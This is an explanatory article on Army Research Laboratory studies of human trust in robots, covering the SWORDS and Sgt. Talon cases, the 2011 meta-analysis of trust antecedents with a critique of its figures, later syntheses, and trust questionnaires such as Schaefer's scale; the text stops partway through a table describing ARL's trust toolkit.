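# Army Research Laboratory research on human trust in robots and automation

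## What does it mean to trust a robot, and why did the Army study it?

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, ask what leads a person to trust a robot, how to measure that trust, and whether it matches what the robot can do. The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL), which conducts and funds much of the Army's long-range research, has worked on these questions with several universities since about 2010. It became interested because of a plan to turn ground robots from remote-controlled tools into partners that act partly on their own, next to soldiers whose lives may depend on them.

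### Two wartime robots

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), a technical report for the laboratory, introduced the problem with two stories from soldiers. One, taken from a 2007 article by the journalist Joel Garreau, is about a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts, the American medal for troops wounded or killed in action. Reason's *Do Androids Dream They Hear Electric Men and Monkeys in the Jungle* reprints an account by a soldier from the unit, Sgt. Michael Maxson of the 737th Ordnance Company. Maxson recalled that the robot had kept working after explosions at close range and had risen to staff sergeant with three Purple Hearts. Once, when it broke down in the middle of a mission, the unit sent in another robot, and an explosion destroyed the replacement.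 Maxson said it was as if Sgt. Talon had shut down because it knew something bad was coming.

Here a soldier counted a breakdown in the robot's favor, though breakdowns ordinarily make people think less of a machine. This was only one remark to a reporter, possibly half a joke, and nothing in the story suggests that the unit took foolish risks because of the robot. Most of Maxson's reasons were also sensible ones about the robot getting the job done.

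The other story is about SWORDS (spelled SWORD in the report), a Talon robot with a light machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired from a remote terminal. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. According to Hancock and colleagues, the system was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to work properly in dangerous situations. The same team's journal article, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), adds that malfunctions had caused unexpected movements. Both versions cite a single source for the story, *Recommended Roles For Uninhabited Team Members Within Mixed-Initiative Combat Teams* (Ogreten, Lackey and Nicholson, 2010), a conference paper about dividing roles between people and machines.

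*Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, an article Magnuson wrote at the time for the trade magazine National Defense, gives a rather different picture. It quotes an executive of the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, who said senior Army leaders were uneasy about safety and had the robots placed in fixed positions behind sandbags. Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, said the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". Fahey also admitted that the Army had rushed the robot's development to meet an urgent request, without thorough engineering.

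*Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper by an Army officer at the Naval War College, quotes the deputy manager of the military's robotics project office as saying that the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not fired their guns in combat. It is therefore too strong to say that the robots were never used. Commanders, rather than the soldiers at the controls, seem to have held them back. Even commanders may have disagreed, since StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007), a thinner source, reports that the commander of the brigade that received the three robots asked for twenty more.

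Accounts of the fault conflict. In Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), a Foster-Miller spokesperson said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the other, testers left the robot running on a 45-degree slope until its motor overheated and shut off, and the robot slid downhill. Years later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the incident happened at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the deployment, and that the chassis had moved, whereas Fahey had spoken of the turret. Shay notes that the Army never publicly explained what happened.

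The lesson of this case depends on the dates. If the manufacturer was right, engineers had already repaired the known faults, and the commanders may have underestimated the robot. If a robot did move by itself just before the deployment, keeping it behind sandbags was reasonable. Hancock and colleagues use SWORDS as an example of soldiers leaving a useful machine idle because they misjudged it. The record supports the weaker claim that doubts about safety kept an armed robot out of the missions for which Foster-Miller had built it.

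### Trust, calibration and their failures

Hancock and colleagues acknowledged that no definition of trust is generally accepted. They adopted one that automation researchers Lee and See had published in 2004, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

Calling trust an attitude separates it from behavior. A soldier may use a robot under orders while doubting it, or trust a robot and leave it behind because walking is faster. The SWORDS operators, whose robots sat behind sandbags on a commander's instruction, may have trusted them completely. The conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability limit the term to cases where something could go wrong and the person would suffer for it. Trust also differs from fondness. People name their cars and boats too, so the name Sgt. Talon is weaker evidence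 of trust than Maxson's statement that the unit always wanted that robot as its main one.

Whether more trust is good depends on what the robot can do. Trust calibration is the match between what a person believes a system can do and what it can actually do. A person overtrusts a system when their trust exceeds its capability and undertrusts it when their trust falls short.

Low trust and undertrust are easy to confuse. Suppose a soldier rates two robots on a trust scale from 1 to 7 and gives each a 2. The first robot fails on six missions out of ten, and the second fails on one in a hundred. A 2 is about right for the first robot, so the soldier's trust in it is low but well calibrated. The same rating is undertrust in the second robot, and the soldier will probably pass up useful help from it. If the soldier had rated both robots a 6, that would have been about right for the second robot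 but overtrust in the first.

To judge calibration, researchers therefore have to record how well the robot performs as well as how much people trust it. A trust score alone is not enough, even one from a full questionnaire like the one that Kristin Schaefer, a co-author of the meta-analysis, later developed for robots. Hancock and colleagues often use "distrust" for the harmful extreme, but a soldier could reasonably be said to distrust both robots in the example, even though only one of those judgments is a mistake.

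People can also calibrate their trust to each situation instead of making a single overall judgment about a robot. In an example from the laboratory's report, a team knows that its robot has trouble getting around certain obstacles. The team members watch it closely on terrain with those obstacles and attend to other things when it is elsewhere. Their trust rises and falls with the robot's chances of success, which is more useful than a moderate level of trust everywhere.

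Poorly calibrated trust does harm by leading people to misuse or disuse a system. Hancock and colleagues drew here on work that co-author Raja Parasuraman had published with Riley in 1997. Misuse is relying on a system beyond its capability, for instance by giving a robot a task it wasn't designed for or by ceasing to check on it. Disuse is failing to use a system that would have helped, for instance by leaving a working robot in its box, switching it off, or deliberately disabling it. In a bomb-disposal unit, misuse might cause the mission to fail, and disuse might mean that a person has to approach the bomb instead of the robot.

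The less people trust a robot, the sooner they step in as it works through a task, according to earlier studies cited by Hancock and colleagues. Whether they needed to step in depends partly on the robot's neglect tolerance. Hancock and colleagues define this as the decline in a semi-autonomous robot's performance as the operator's attention goes elsewhere or the task becomes more complex, so a steep decline means low tolerance. A robot that can follow a road unattended for ten minutes has much higher neglect tolerance than one that drifts off the road after twenty seconds.

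Hancock and colleagues sometimes use the phrase more loosely, for the amount of neglect that an operator allows. It is better to keep the two meanings separate, because problems arise when the amounts they describe don't match. An operator who ignores a robot for too long may struggle to understand the situation when it finally needs help. The journal version adds that an operator who watches a capable robot too closely neglects their own work, and the team does worse.

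### Are robots different from other automation?

Psychologists and engineers had studied trust in machines since the 1980s, mostly in automated systems that stay in one place or exist only as software. In 2011 it was unclear how much of that work applied to robots. Hancock and colleagues wrote that it might not apply because robots move around, designers often make them look like people or animals, and many are meant to work at a distance from their operators.

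The SWORDS episode illustrates the point about movement fairly vividly. A decision aid, meaning software that recommends a choice on a screen, can give terrible advice, but it cannot swing a machine gun in the wrong direction. The point about appearance is less secure, because attachment, at least, does not seem to require a humanlike body. Soldiers grew attached to bomb-disposal robots that look nothing like people. A former Army warrant officer quoted in Reason described soldiers taping a magazine picture of a woman to a robot's antenna and giving the machine a name.

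All of this was supposition. Hancock and colleagues said that experiments would have to establish any difference, and that "few if any" researchers had compared trust in robots directly with trust in other automation. They noted that some researchers wanted to study robots separately, arguing that robots bring uncertainty and vulnerability that other automation lacks. One could equally assume that the two kinds of trust are much the same until evidence shows otherwise.

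If trust in robots works like trust in autopilots and alarms, the Army could draw on decades of findings; otherwise, it had only a small and recent literature to use. Hancock and colleagues used the older research to decide which influences on trust to look for, but included only studies of robots in their 2011 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results.

### Why the Army paid for the research

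By around 2010, the US military had sent at least 6,000 ground robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Shay. The popular models weighed 50 to 100 pounds and moved at up to about six miles an hour. Each needed its own operator, who in a city usually had to stay within a few dozen yards because walls blocked the radio signal. An operator who steers every movement has to trust the wiring, the motors and the radio link. Once a robot chooses its own route or decides what is worth reporting, a soldier also has to trust its choices. The Army wanted robots that could make such decisions. Congress had decided in 2001 that a third of ground combat vehicles should be uncrewed by 2015, and according to Hancock and colleagues, the military's yearly budget for robot research grew from roughly $40 million to almost $1 billion over twenty years.

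The laboratory did this work mainly through the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a partnership with companies and universities. The U.S. Army's *Army leverages private industry, academia to advance robotics research* (2010) announced $63.2 million for the alliance over five years, with an option for five more years and another $66.5 million. General Dynamics Robotic Systems led a consortium of eight organizations, including Boston Dynamics, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Central Florida (UCF). The money was for research on perception, machine intelligence, human-robot interaction, and manipulation and movement. Jon Bornstein, who managed the alliance for the laboratory, compared the robots he envisioned to the dogs that work with soldiers, and spoke of an intuitive bond and "a trust" between the two.

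The partners did not think existing robots had earned such a bond. The Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance's *FY 2011 Annual Program Plan* (2011) describes them as "notoriously opaque and distrusted" because they would change course or stop during a mission for no apparent reason and could not explain what they were doing. The plan's remedy was largely technical. It would give the robot a model of its own behavior and a way to tell soldiers about it. In UCF's announcement of its part in the alliance, Randall Shumaker, the head of the university's simulation institute, called trust a significant hurdle and traced it instead to a fear of betrayal, familiar from science fiction. A robot that explains itself well might ease worries about its unexplained behavior without easing that fear.

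Trust was a small part of a large engineering program. Only one of the 37 research tasks in the 2011 plan, H3, has trust in its title. That year, 21 percent of the allocation went to work on getting robots to recognize objects and activities around them, while 9 percent went to the theme that covered robots' understanding of themselves and their teammates.

The 2011 meta-analysis came out of task H3. Peter Hancock of UCF was the principal investigator, and Deborah Billings and Schaefer also worked on it at UCF (the laboratory's version lists Schaefer as Oleson). Jessie Chen, of ARL's Human Research and Engineering Directorate, was a co-author and the laboratory's responsible person for the report. The other co-authors, Parasuraman and Ewart de Visser, were at George Mason University, which was not a member of the consortium. Schaefer later joined ARL, whose researchers went on to study vehicle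 crews in simulators and live-fire trials.

The armed robots took longer to arrive than their backers had hoped. The Army had a requirement for 80 more machines like SWORDS, but nobody ever built them, and almost a decade after the deployment to Iraq, Magnuson found no armed ground robots in the US military's inventory. By 2026, Army units were testing ground robots for jobs such as clearing a path through obstacles. Oliverio (2026) reports in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* that soldiers at Fort Bragg tested autonomous trucks and robotic breaching equipment alongside drone swarms in August. The trial also included an anti-drone turret, which still needed a person's authorization to act.

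## What makes people trust a robot?

A 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that a robot's performance affects trust more than anything else about the robot, its user or the setting. This finding is useful to engineers, who can make a robot more reliable but cannot choose the personality of the soldier who will use it. There was less evidence than the ranking suggests, though, and some of it came from systems that do not seem to have been robots. Later syntheses still ranked performance first but found clearer effects of people's own traits.

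### Finding the studies

Hancock and colleagues searched library databases, the laboratory's technical reports and Google for work on trust in robots. They also checked reference lists and asked experts in the military, industry and universities what they had missed. They used the results to list possible influences on trust. They then searched again, pairing "robot" and "trust" with terms such as "false alarm", "workload" and "culture", until no new papers turned up.

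A study had to meet four conditions to be included. It had to measure trust as the outcome of something the experimenters varied, so studies that varied trust itself did not count. The trust had to be in a robot, which ruled out research on decision aids. People had to watch or interact with a physical or simulated robot. The paper also had to report enough statistics to calculate an effect size, a measure of how strongly a factor is associated with trust.

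According to their technical report, Hancock and colleagues started with 168 articles. They dropped 78 about trust in people, computers or other automation, and 42 that contained no data. Of the remaining 48, 23 had not measured trust as an outcome and 6 lacked the necessary statistics, which left 19. In the journal article, 29 is the total number of empirical papers the search found, but in the report's method section, it is the number of empirical papers the team rejected. The report's appendices list only 18 different papers among those used. These discrepancies don't change any effect size, but they make the selection hard to retrace.

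### Three groups of influences

An antecedent of trust is a feature of the robot, the person or the setting that may raise or lower trust. Hancock and colleagues sorted antecedents into three groups:

- Robot-related antecedents include performance, such as reliability, predictability and false alarms, and attributes, such as the robot's type, personality, humanlike features and closeness to the person.
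- Human-related antecedents include abilities, such as expertise and awareness of the situation, and characteristics, such as self-confidence, attitudes toward robots and a general readiness to trust.
- Environmental antecedents include features of the team, such as culture and communication, and features of the task, such as its type and complexity.

Hancock and colleagues found few or no studies on several of the antecedents they listed, including training, self-confidence and workload. Some of the categories they assigned are also debatable. They counted a participant's national culture as part of the environment, although it could just as well be a trait of the person, and this choice affects the results.

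### From single studies to averages

The papers contained two kinds of results, so the team ran two analyses. One pooled 69 correlations from 10 papers. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two things vary together. The other analysis pooled 47 differences between groups from 12 papers, for instance between people who worked with a reliable robot and people who worked with an unreliable one. It used Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Two of the 12 papers reported on the same data, so the team counted them as 11 studies.

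A d can be converted into an r. The first entry in the report's appendix of correlations, for predictability, has a d of 1.08. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula gives

r = d / √(d² + 4) = 1.08 / √(1.17 + 4) = 0.48

which matches the correlation in the appendix. Under the conventions that Hancock and colleagues used, an r of 0.10 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.40 large. For d the corresponding values are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80.

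Large studies estimate an effect more precisely than small ones, so the team weighted each effect by the inverse of its variance. Suppose one study of about 100 people finds a d of 0.8 with a variance of 0.04, and another of about 25 people finds a d of 0.2 with a variance of 0.16. Their weights are 1/0.04 = 25 and 1/0.16 = 6.25. The weighted average is (25 × 0.8 + 6.25 × 0.2) / 31.25 = 0.68, while the unweighted average is 0.5.

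The table shows the team's results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses where they calculated them.

| Influence | Correlation (r) | Studies | Group difference (d) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 10 | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.89) | 11 |
| Robot | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 8 | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85) | 8 |
| Robot performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
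| Robot attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 8 |
| Human | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Environment | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) | 5 |

Performance was more strongly related to trust than any other factor in both analyses. Hancock and colleagues concluded that neither human nor environmental factors were strongly associated with trust, writing that the correlation intervals for both included zero. In their table, only the interval for human factors includes zero. The environmental interval starts at 0.02, so that association is small but distinguishable from zero.

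In both analyses, the overall figure is also larger than the figures for robot, human and environment, which is odd because an average of all the individual effects would have to fall between the averages of its parts. Averaging within each study first can produce this result, because a paper on several influences then counts once in the total and once in each part. Dropped minus signs could also explain it. The unweighted average of the 11 studies' mean differences is about 0.47, but counting the two negative means as positive raises it to 0.71, the published figure. The same change raises the robot average from 0.56 to the published 0.67. This may be a coincidence, since the calculation leaves out the weighting and does not reproduce the figures for attributes or environment.

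The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain. The team calculated that sampling error accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in the performance correlations. They cited a rule of thumb that effects are reasonably uniform when this share reaches 75 percent, but it was no higher than 48 percent in any of their categories. They noted that having so few studies could produce such low values. Even so, an average of very different effects is a poor guide to how any particular robot would affect trust.

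### How strong was the evidence on performance?

The experimental figure for performance comes from two studies. In a 2008 dissertation by Ross at UCF, people trusted the more reliable system more in eight of nine comparisons, and the average d was 0.71. The second study is a 2010 paper by Tsui, Desai and Yanco on how bystanders see robots. Its "performance" effects averaged 0.74, but they concern behavior such as speed. People mostly trusted slower robots more, and a slow robot is not necessarily better at its job. The experimental evidence that reliability raises trust in robots therefore came only from Ross's dissertation. Hancock and colleagues acknowledged that two studies might give an unstable estimate, but thought it reassuring that both effects were sizable.

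The correlational figure has a worse problem. It draws on 19 correlations from five papers, and the six largest come from two papers whose titles concern automation. Five of them, from 0.48 to 0.69, are from *The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection* (Biros, Daly and Gunsch, 2004), and the largest, 0.86, is from *Pilot Opinions of Cockpit Automation Issues* (Tenney, Rogers and Pew, 1998). The team's second condition should have excluded such research. The report's appendix lists the paper by Biros and colleagues as rejected, under the heading of trust in automation, but the team still used its correlations.

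The other 13 performance correlations have an unweighted average of almost exactly zero. A proper reanalysis would need the weights, but this average shows how much the published 0.34 depends on those two papers. The nine correlations for reliability in Ross's dissertation average about −0.02, even though its nine group comparisons show a strong effect in the opposite direction. The report does not explain which variables were correlated.

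The experiments are the stronger of the two kinds of evidence because the experimenter changed the robot's reliability and then measured trust. The general conclusion is also plausible because earlier research on automation had found that people lose trust in a system as its errors increase. But the 2011 analysis gave little independent evidence that the same was true of robots, and its correlation of 0.34 should not be read as a measurement of trust in robots.

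Three studies compared a robot in the same room with one that people saw remotely or on a screen. All four of their comparisons favored the robot that was present, with d between 0.37 and 1.45. Humanlike features had much less effect. Ross's dissertation supplied 12 correlations for them, which averaged close to zero. Because the "attribute" averages combine presence with humanlike features, they understate the support for presence, which is the more useful finding.

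### Were people's own traits unimportant?

The experimental figure for human factors, −0.02, is weak evidence that a user's traits make no difference, because it combines only two studies. Kidd's 2003 master's thesis found practically no difference between men and women (d = 0.01). A 2005 study by Scopelliti, Giuliani and Fornara found that young adults trusted robots considerably more than older adults did (d = −0.88).

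A plain average of the two would be about −0.44. To get −0.02, one has to solve

0.01w − 0.88(1 − w) = −0.02

which gives the gender study a weight, w, of about 97 percent. The two studies had 202 participants between them. If the weights roughly followed sample size, as inverse-variance weights usually do, the age study would have had about seven participants. The published figure is therefore probably a mistake.

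Even a correct average would mean little. A positive d for reliability means that people trust the more reliable robot more, but the sign of d for age or gender depends on which group the researcher subtracts from the other. Large differences in opposite directions can therefore cancel out, even though both show that people differ.

The team recorded cultural differences in another way, as positive effects regardless of which group trusted the robot more. Chinese participants trusted a robot more than Germans did in one study (d = +1.70), and Americans trusted a robot more than Chinese participants did in two others. Hancock and colleagues had classed culture as an environmental factor, so these differences raised the average for the environment, while the age difference lowered the average for people. If the team had classed culture as a human factor, people's traits would have looked far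 more important.

The human correlations are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The unweighted average of the 17 correlations is 0.26, but the published weighted average is 0.09. They range from −0.52, for one measure of attitudes toward robots, to 0.77, for a personality trait. The weighting could explain the gap if the largest studies had the lowest correlations, but the appendix does not list sample sizes by study. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that individual differences do not matter, and attributed the weak result to a shortage of research.

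### From questionnaires to the battlefield

All the studies in the appendices measured trust by asking people about it. Researchers almost always asked once, after a single interaction, so the results describe a momentary judgment, not how trust grows or breaks down over months of use. Participants said whether they would trust a robot in a risky situation, or acted in a simulated one, but they did not have to depend on the robot for their safety.

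For this reason, the technical report calls the data "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the real world and how their trust develops there. The journal article, which more people have probably read, omits this warning but keeps a milder one, that what people say about trusting a robot does not always match what they do.

A large effect size also shows only that a factor raises trust, not that it improves calibration. For instance, people may trust a robot more because it is in the room, even though its abilities haven't changed. Hancock and colleagues, with unused military robots in mind, recommended "training that encourages trust in specific robots". Such training would produce overtrust in a robot that often fails.

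### What later syntheses changed

Several members of the team next studied automation in general. Schaefer, Billings and colleagues compared the evidence on automation with the 2011 results for robots in a report. In the journal version, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016) pooled 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. They used Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size.

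In the group comparisons, human factors had an average effect of 0.49, almost the same as the 0.53 for features of the automation. The correlations were 0.16 for human factors and 0.41 for the automation. There were too few results on the environment to calculate an average. The group comparisons therefore no longer supported the idea that a person's traits hardly matter, at least for automation as a whole, but the correlation with trust was still much stronger for the automation's features.

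*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) updated the 2011 analysis with newer research. It found support for all three groups of antecedents and identified significant individual influences within each. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a paper on older adults and assistive robots, the update found that robot factors had the strongest effect and that personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots also had significant effects. This summary lists culture among the user's traits, which the 2011 scheme did not.

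In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) reproduces correlations from the update to use as targets for a computer model. These correlations are second-hand, but they allow a comparison with 2011.

| Influence | 2011 analysis (r) | 2021 update (r), from Kalluri |
|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Human | 0.09 | 0.27 for abilities, 0.22 for characteristics |
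| Environment | 0.11 | 0.27 for the team, 0.17 for the task |

On these figures, human factors are still weak compared with performance, but they are no longer negligible. The confidence intervals for both kinds of human factor are well above zero, at 0.17 to 0.36 for abilities and 0.14 to 0.30 for characteristics. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in trust associated with a factor, which is 36 percent for performance, compared with about 7 percent for abilities and 5 percent for characteristics. The biggest change since 2011 is in the robot's attributes, whose correlation with trust went from almost zero to large.

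The number of studies behind the new figures is less clear. Kalluri gives 69 in one passage and 142 in another. The larger number is the sum of the study counts for the six subgroups, so it may count some studies more than once. Either number is far larger than the 18 papers used in 2011, and the performance estimate alone draws on 66 studies.

Research suggests that factors other than performance also influence trust in artificial intelligence. In a meta-analysis of 65 articles, Kaplan, Kessler and Brill found that features of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. The AI's reliability and humanlike qualities were both significant predictors.

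In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, another group (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) followed up the 2011 analysis by testing the importance of performance with robot studies published from January 2011 to mid-2020. They found 5,309 records and sorted the studies they kept by what made the participants vulnerable. Some participants had to rely on a robot whose competence was uncertain. Others gave a robot personal information, risked money in an economic game, or worked close to a large, heavy machine.

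They reported that trust was most likely to rise in studies where people relied on a robot of uncertain competence, and recommended improving performance in those situations. However, only one of their two statistical models gave a significant result. That model treated each kind of vulnerability as a separate predictor to test whether its effect differed from zero. They used the other model to compare the kinds with one another and found no significant difference. Their analysis therefore supports the view that a robot's performance affects trust, but it does not establish that performance matters more than the other sources of vulnerability they examined.

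## How can trust in a robot be measured?

The 2011 meta-analysis used self-reports, in which people answer questions about their own trust, and the wording of such questions varies widely. *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) describes researchers who ask only "Do you trust this robot?" and others who take a questionnaire about human organizations and replace "top management" with "the robot". Trust scores from two studies can therefore measure different things. Schaefer tried to solve this problem with a questionnaire designed to measure trust in robots. ARL researchers later also used soldiers' speech, heartbeats and eye movements to measure trust, because a questionnaire cannot track how it changes during a mission.

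### Schaefer's questionnaire

Schaefer developed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) for a doctorate at UCF in 2013, with partial funding from ARL, and published it as a book chapter in 2016. Yagoda had already developed a scale of this kind in *WHAT! You want me to trust a ROBOT?*, consulting experts in one study and assessing the resulting questions in a second. Schaefer wanted a scale that could detect changes in trust, so people complete it both before and after they interact with a robot.

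Developing the scale took six experiments. Two examined which features and functions lead people to classify a machine as a robot, and Schaefer used the results to help assemble a pool of 172 possible items (156 in the published chapter). Item-reduction techniques and expert review cut the pool to 40. The last two experiments tested the scale's validity. The experts also recommended a short form of 14 items, which Schaefer thought might be enough for some tasks.

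Each item completes one of two stems, "What % of the time will this robot be…" or "What % of the time will this robot…". The endings include "dependable", "friendly", "lifelike", "malfunction", "follow directions" and "keep classified information secure". People answer from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and the result is a single percentage.

A high rating on an item like "malfunction" indicates low trust, so the scorer has to subtract it from 100 before averaging. Suppose a soldier gives a robot 80 for "dependable", 90 for "follow directions" and 70 for "provide feedback", but 20 for "malfunction" and 10 for "have errors". The last two become 80 and 90, and the score is

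(80 + 90 + 70 + 80 + 90) / 5 = 82 percent.

Comparing a soldier's answer on a single item with the robot's success rate can show whether the soldier's trust is calibrated. If a soldier answers 90 for "function successfully" and the robot succeeds in 60 missions out of 100, the soldier is overestimating it. The total score cannot be used this way, because it includes items that have little to do with success. If a bomb-disposal robot gets 90, after any reversals, on 36 of the 40 items, and 0 on "friendly", "pleasant", "conscious" and "lifelike", its total score is 36 × 90 / 40 = 81, nine points lower because it lacks qualities that its job does not require.

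Whether those items belong in the scale depends on how trust is defined. Schaefer's chapter does not define it, according to *Trust Perception Scale-HRI*, a George Mason University review page in the HRI Scale Database. Under Lee and See's definition, lifelikeness could influence trust but would not be part of it. If researchers make a robot more lifelike in an experiment and its trust score rises, some of the increase may come from the "lifelike" item itself.

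The reviewers gave the chapter 31 percent, or 4 of the 13 points on their checklist. They credited Schaefer with explaining how items were written and removed, listing the final items, and testing validity. They found no measure of reliability (whether the items give consistent results), no factor analysis (a check on which items vary together), and fewer than ten participants for each item in the original pool. Ten participants for each of the 172 items would require 1,720 people. By comparison, the HRI Scale Database's *A Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) lists a score of 85 percent for Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb's ten-item questionnaire about factory robots.

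These ratings partly measure how thorough the reporting is. The HRI Scale Database applies its checklist to individual papers, so the chapter gets no credit for an analysis that appears only in a dissertation. A more practical problem is that the chapter identifies only 11 of the 14 short-form items, so anyone relying on it alone would have to guess the other three. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues used a 14-item version, so at least some researchers had the full list.

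### Do the questions fit the robot?

Chita-Tegmark and colleagues tested whether people think trust questions make sense for a given robot. They added two answer options to every question, "Non-applicable to robots in general" and "Non-applicable to this robot". In the first of two online studies, 78 people read about a guide robot that takes a detour into the wrong room and spins in circles. Later in the story, a fire alarm sounds, and the robot beckons the reader away from a lit exit sign. Each person then completed one of four sets of questions, and 16 people received Schaefer's short form.

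None of the 16 people marked any of Schaefer's items as inapplicable to robots in general, but on average they marked 14.7 percent of the items, or about two of the 14, as inapplicable to this robot. The figure was only 2 percent for a questionnaire about willingness to rely on the robot. Sixteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that Schaefer's short form suits robots in general better than it suits some individual robots.

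Questions about a robot's character worked less well. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) describes an alternative scale by Malle and Ullman, who reduced 62 items to 16. Some items concern reliability and capability, and others concern sincerity and ethics. People who received the sincerity and ethics items marked about a third of them as inapplicable to any robot, and nearly half marked "principled" as inapplicable.

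Most questionnaires have no such option, so people have to enter something. If a person rates 12 of Schaefer's short-form items at 80 and puts 0 for two that seem meaningless, the score drops from 80 to 69. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found that overall scores were fairly robust to this problem, but warned that researchers may misinterpret them. When they switched to a humanoid robot playing a game, people changed their views on which items applied, even for items that supposedly did not apply to robots in general. It may therefore be impossible to write a list of questions that suits every robot. According to the HRI Scale Database, the current version of the MDMT has a simpler remedy, a box that turns an item into a missing value.

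Different questionnaires can also produce different results for the same robot. In *A Comparison Of Trust Measures In Human–Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Kessler, Larios and colleagues (2017) used a scale for automation and a scale for robots in the same scenario and got conflicting results. They suggested that the two scales might measure separate things and might not be interchangeable. If so, researchers who compare trust in robots with trust in other automation need to use the same scale for both, or they may mistake a difference between the scales for a difference in trust.

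The concern about borrowed scales now extends to newer systems. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) object in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* that researchers studying AI have to use questionnaires that come from other disciplines and have not been validated for AI. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises a similar concern that surveys about people or automation may miss what is specific to teams that include autonomous agents.

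Writing new questions for a particular use does not guarantee a better scale. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argued that general questionnaires, including Schaefer's, miss what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle. At the Army's Armaments Center, they wrote their own questionnaire with advice from experienced soldiers. Some of its questions compared the AI with a "battle buddy". They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, and a factor analysis of the answers from three of those events produced four factors, one of which made little sense. They concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing and asked about two things at once.

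### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a 12-item questionnaire about trust in automation in 2000, and ARL has used it in many studies. People rate statements such as "I can trust the system" from 1 to 7. The first five statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and the other seven express trust. Jian and colleagues considered trust and distrust to be opposites, so they reversed the ratings of the first five and combined all 12 into one score.

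In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption with data from six ARL studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets. After they removed incomplete and suspicious answers, 503 questionnaires remained. Because some people had filled in the form up to 22 times, the researchers also analyzed a smaller set with one questionnaire from each of 91 people. In both sets, the distrust items formed one factor and the trust items another. The two factors had a correlation of 0.56 in the full set and 0.69 in the smaller one. Spain and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2008.

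Wright and colleagues recommend scoring the two factors separately. That could distinguish a soldier who has no opinion of a new robot, and so scores low on both, from one who distrusts it. But the two factors might also result from the wording and order of the items. All the distrust items are negative in tone and come first, so people who read quickly or tend to agree with whatever they read could produce the same pattern. The factor analysis cannot rule this out.

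To show the benefit of separate scores, Wright and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 20 people used four versions of a target-recognition aid. With the single score, people trusted the aid less when it left gaps in its reasoning for them to fill than when it filled the gaps and showed the result (d = 0.62). With separate scores, the drop in average trust from 5.16 to 4.50 was only marginally significant, and distrust did not change significantly. They emphasize a significant interaction, meaning that the gap between trust and distrust varied across the versions. This part of the reanalysis added little, because the single score already reflects that gap by adding the trust items to the reversed distrust items.

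A second result gives more support to scoring trust and distrust separately. People who thought the aid made more errors gave lower ratings on the trust items in all four versions, but their ratings on the distrust items were clearly higher in only one. The distrust items may therefore measure something other than perceived reliability. Schaefer's scale also combines reversed negative items with positive ones to produce a single percentage. The chapter reports no factor analysis, so the same doubt applies to that percentage.

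### ARL's trust toolkit

Answering a questionnaire during a mission interrupts it. Crews can instead rate a robot before and after an exercise, as they did in the gunnery studies, but those ratings will not show whether trust fell and recovered in between. Krausman, Neubauer and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams*, therefore proposed a set of methods for measuring trust in human-autonomy teams, which consist of people and at least one system that acts partly on its own. The methods fall into five groups: questionnaires, communication, physiology, behavior and facial expressions.

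ARL and DCS Corporation turned part of this framework into software, the Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3). *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the components in the table.

| Component | What it records | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
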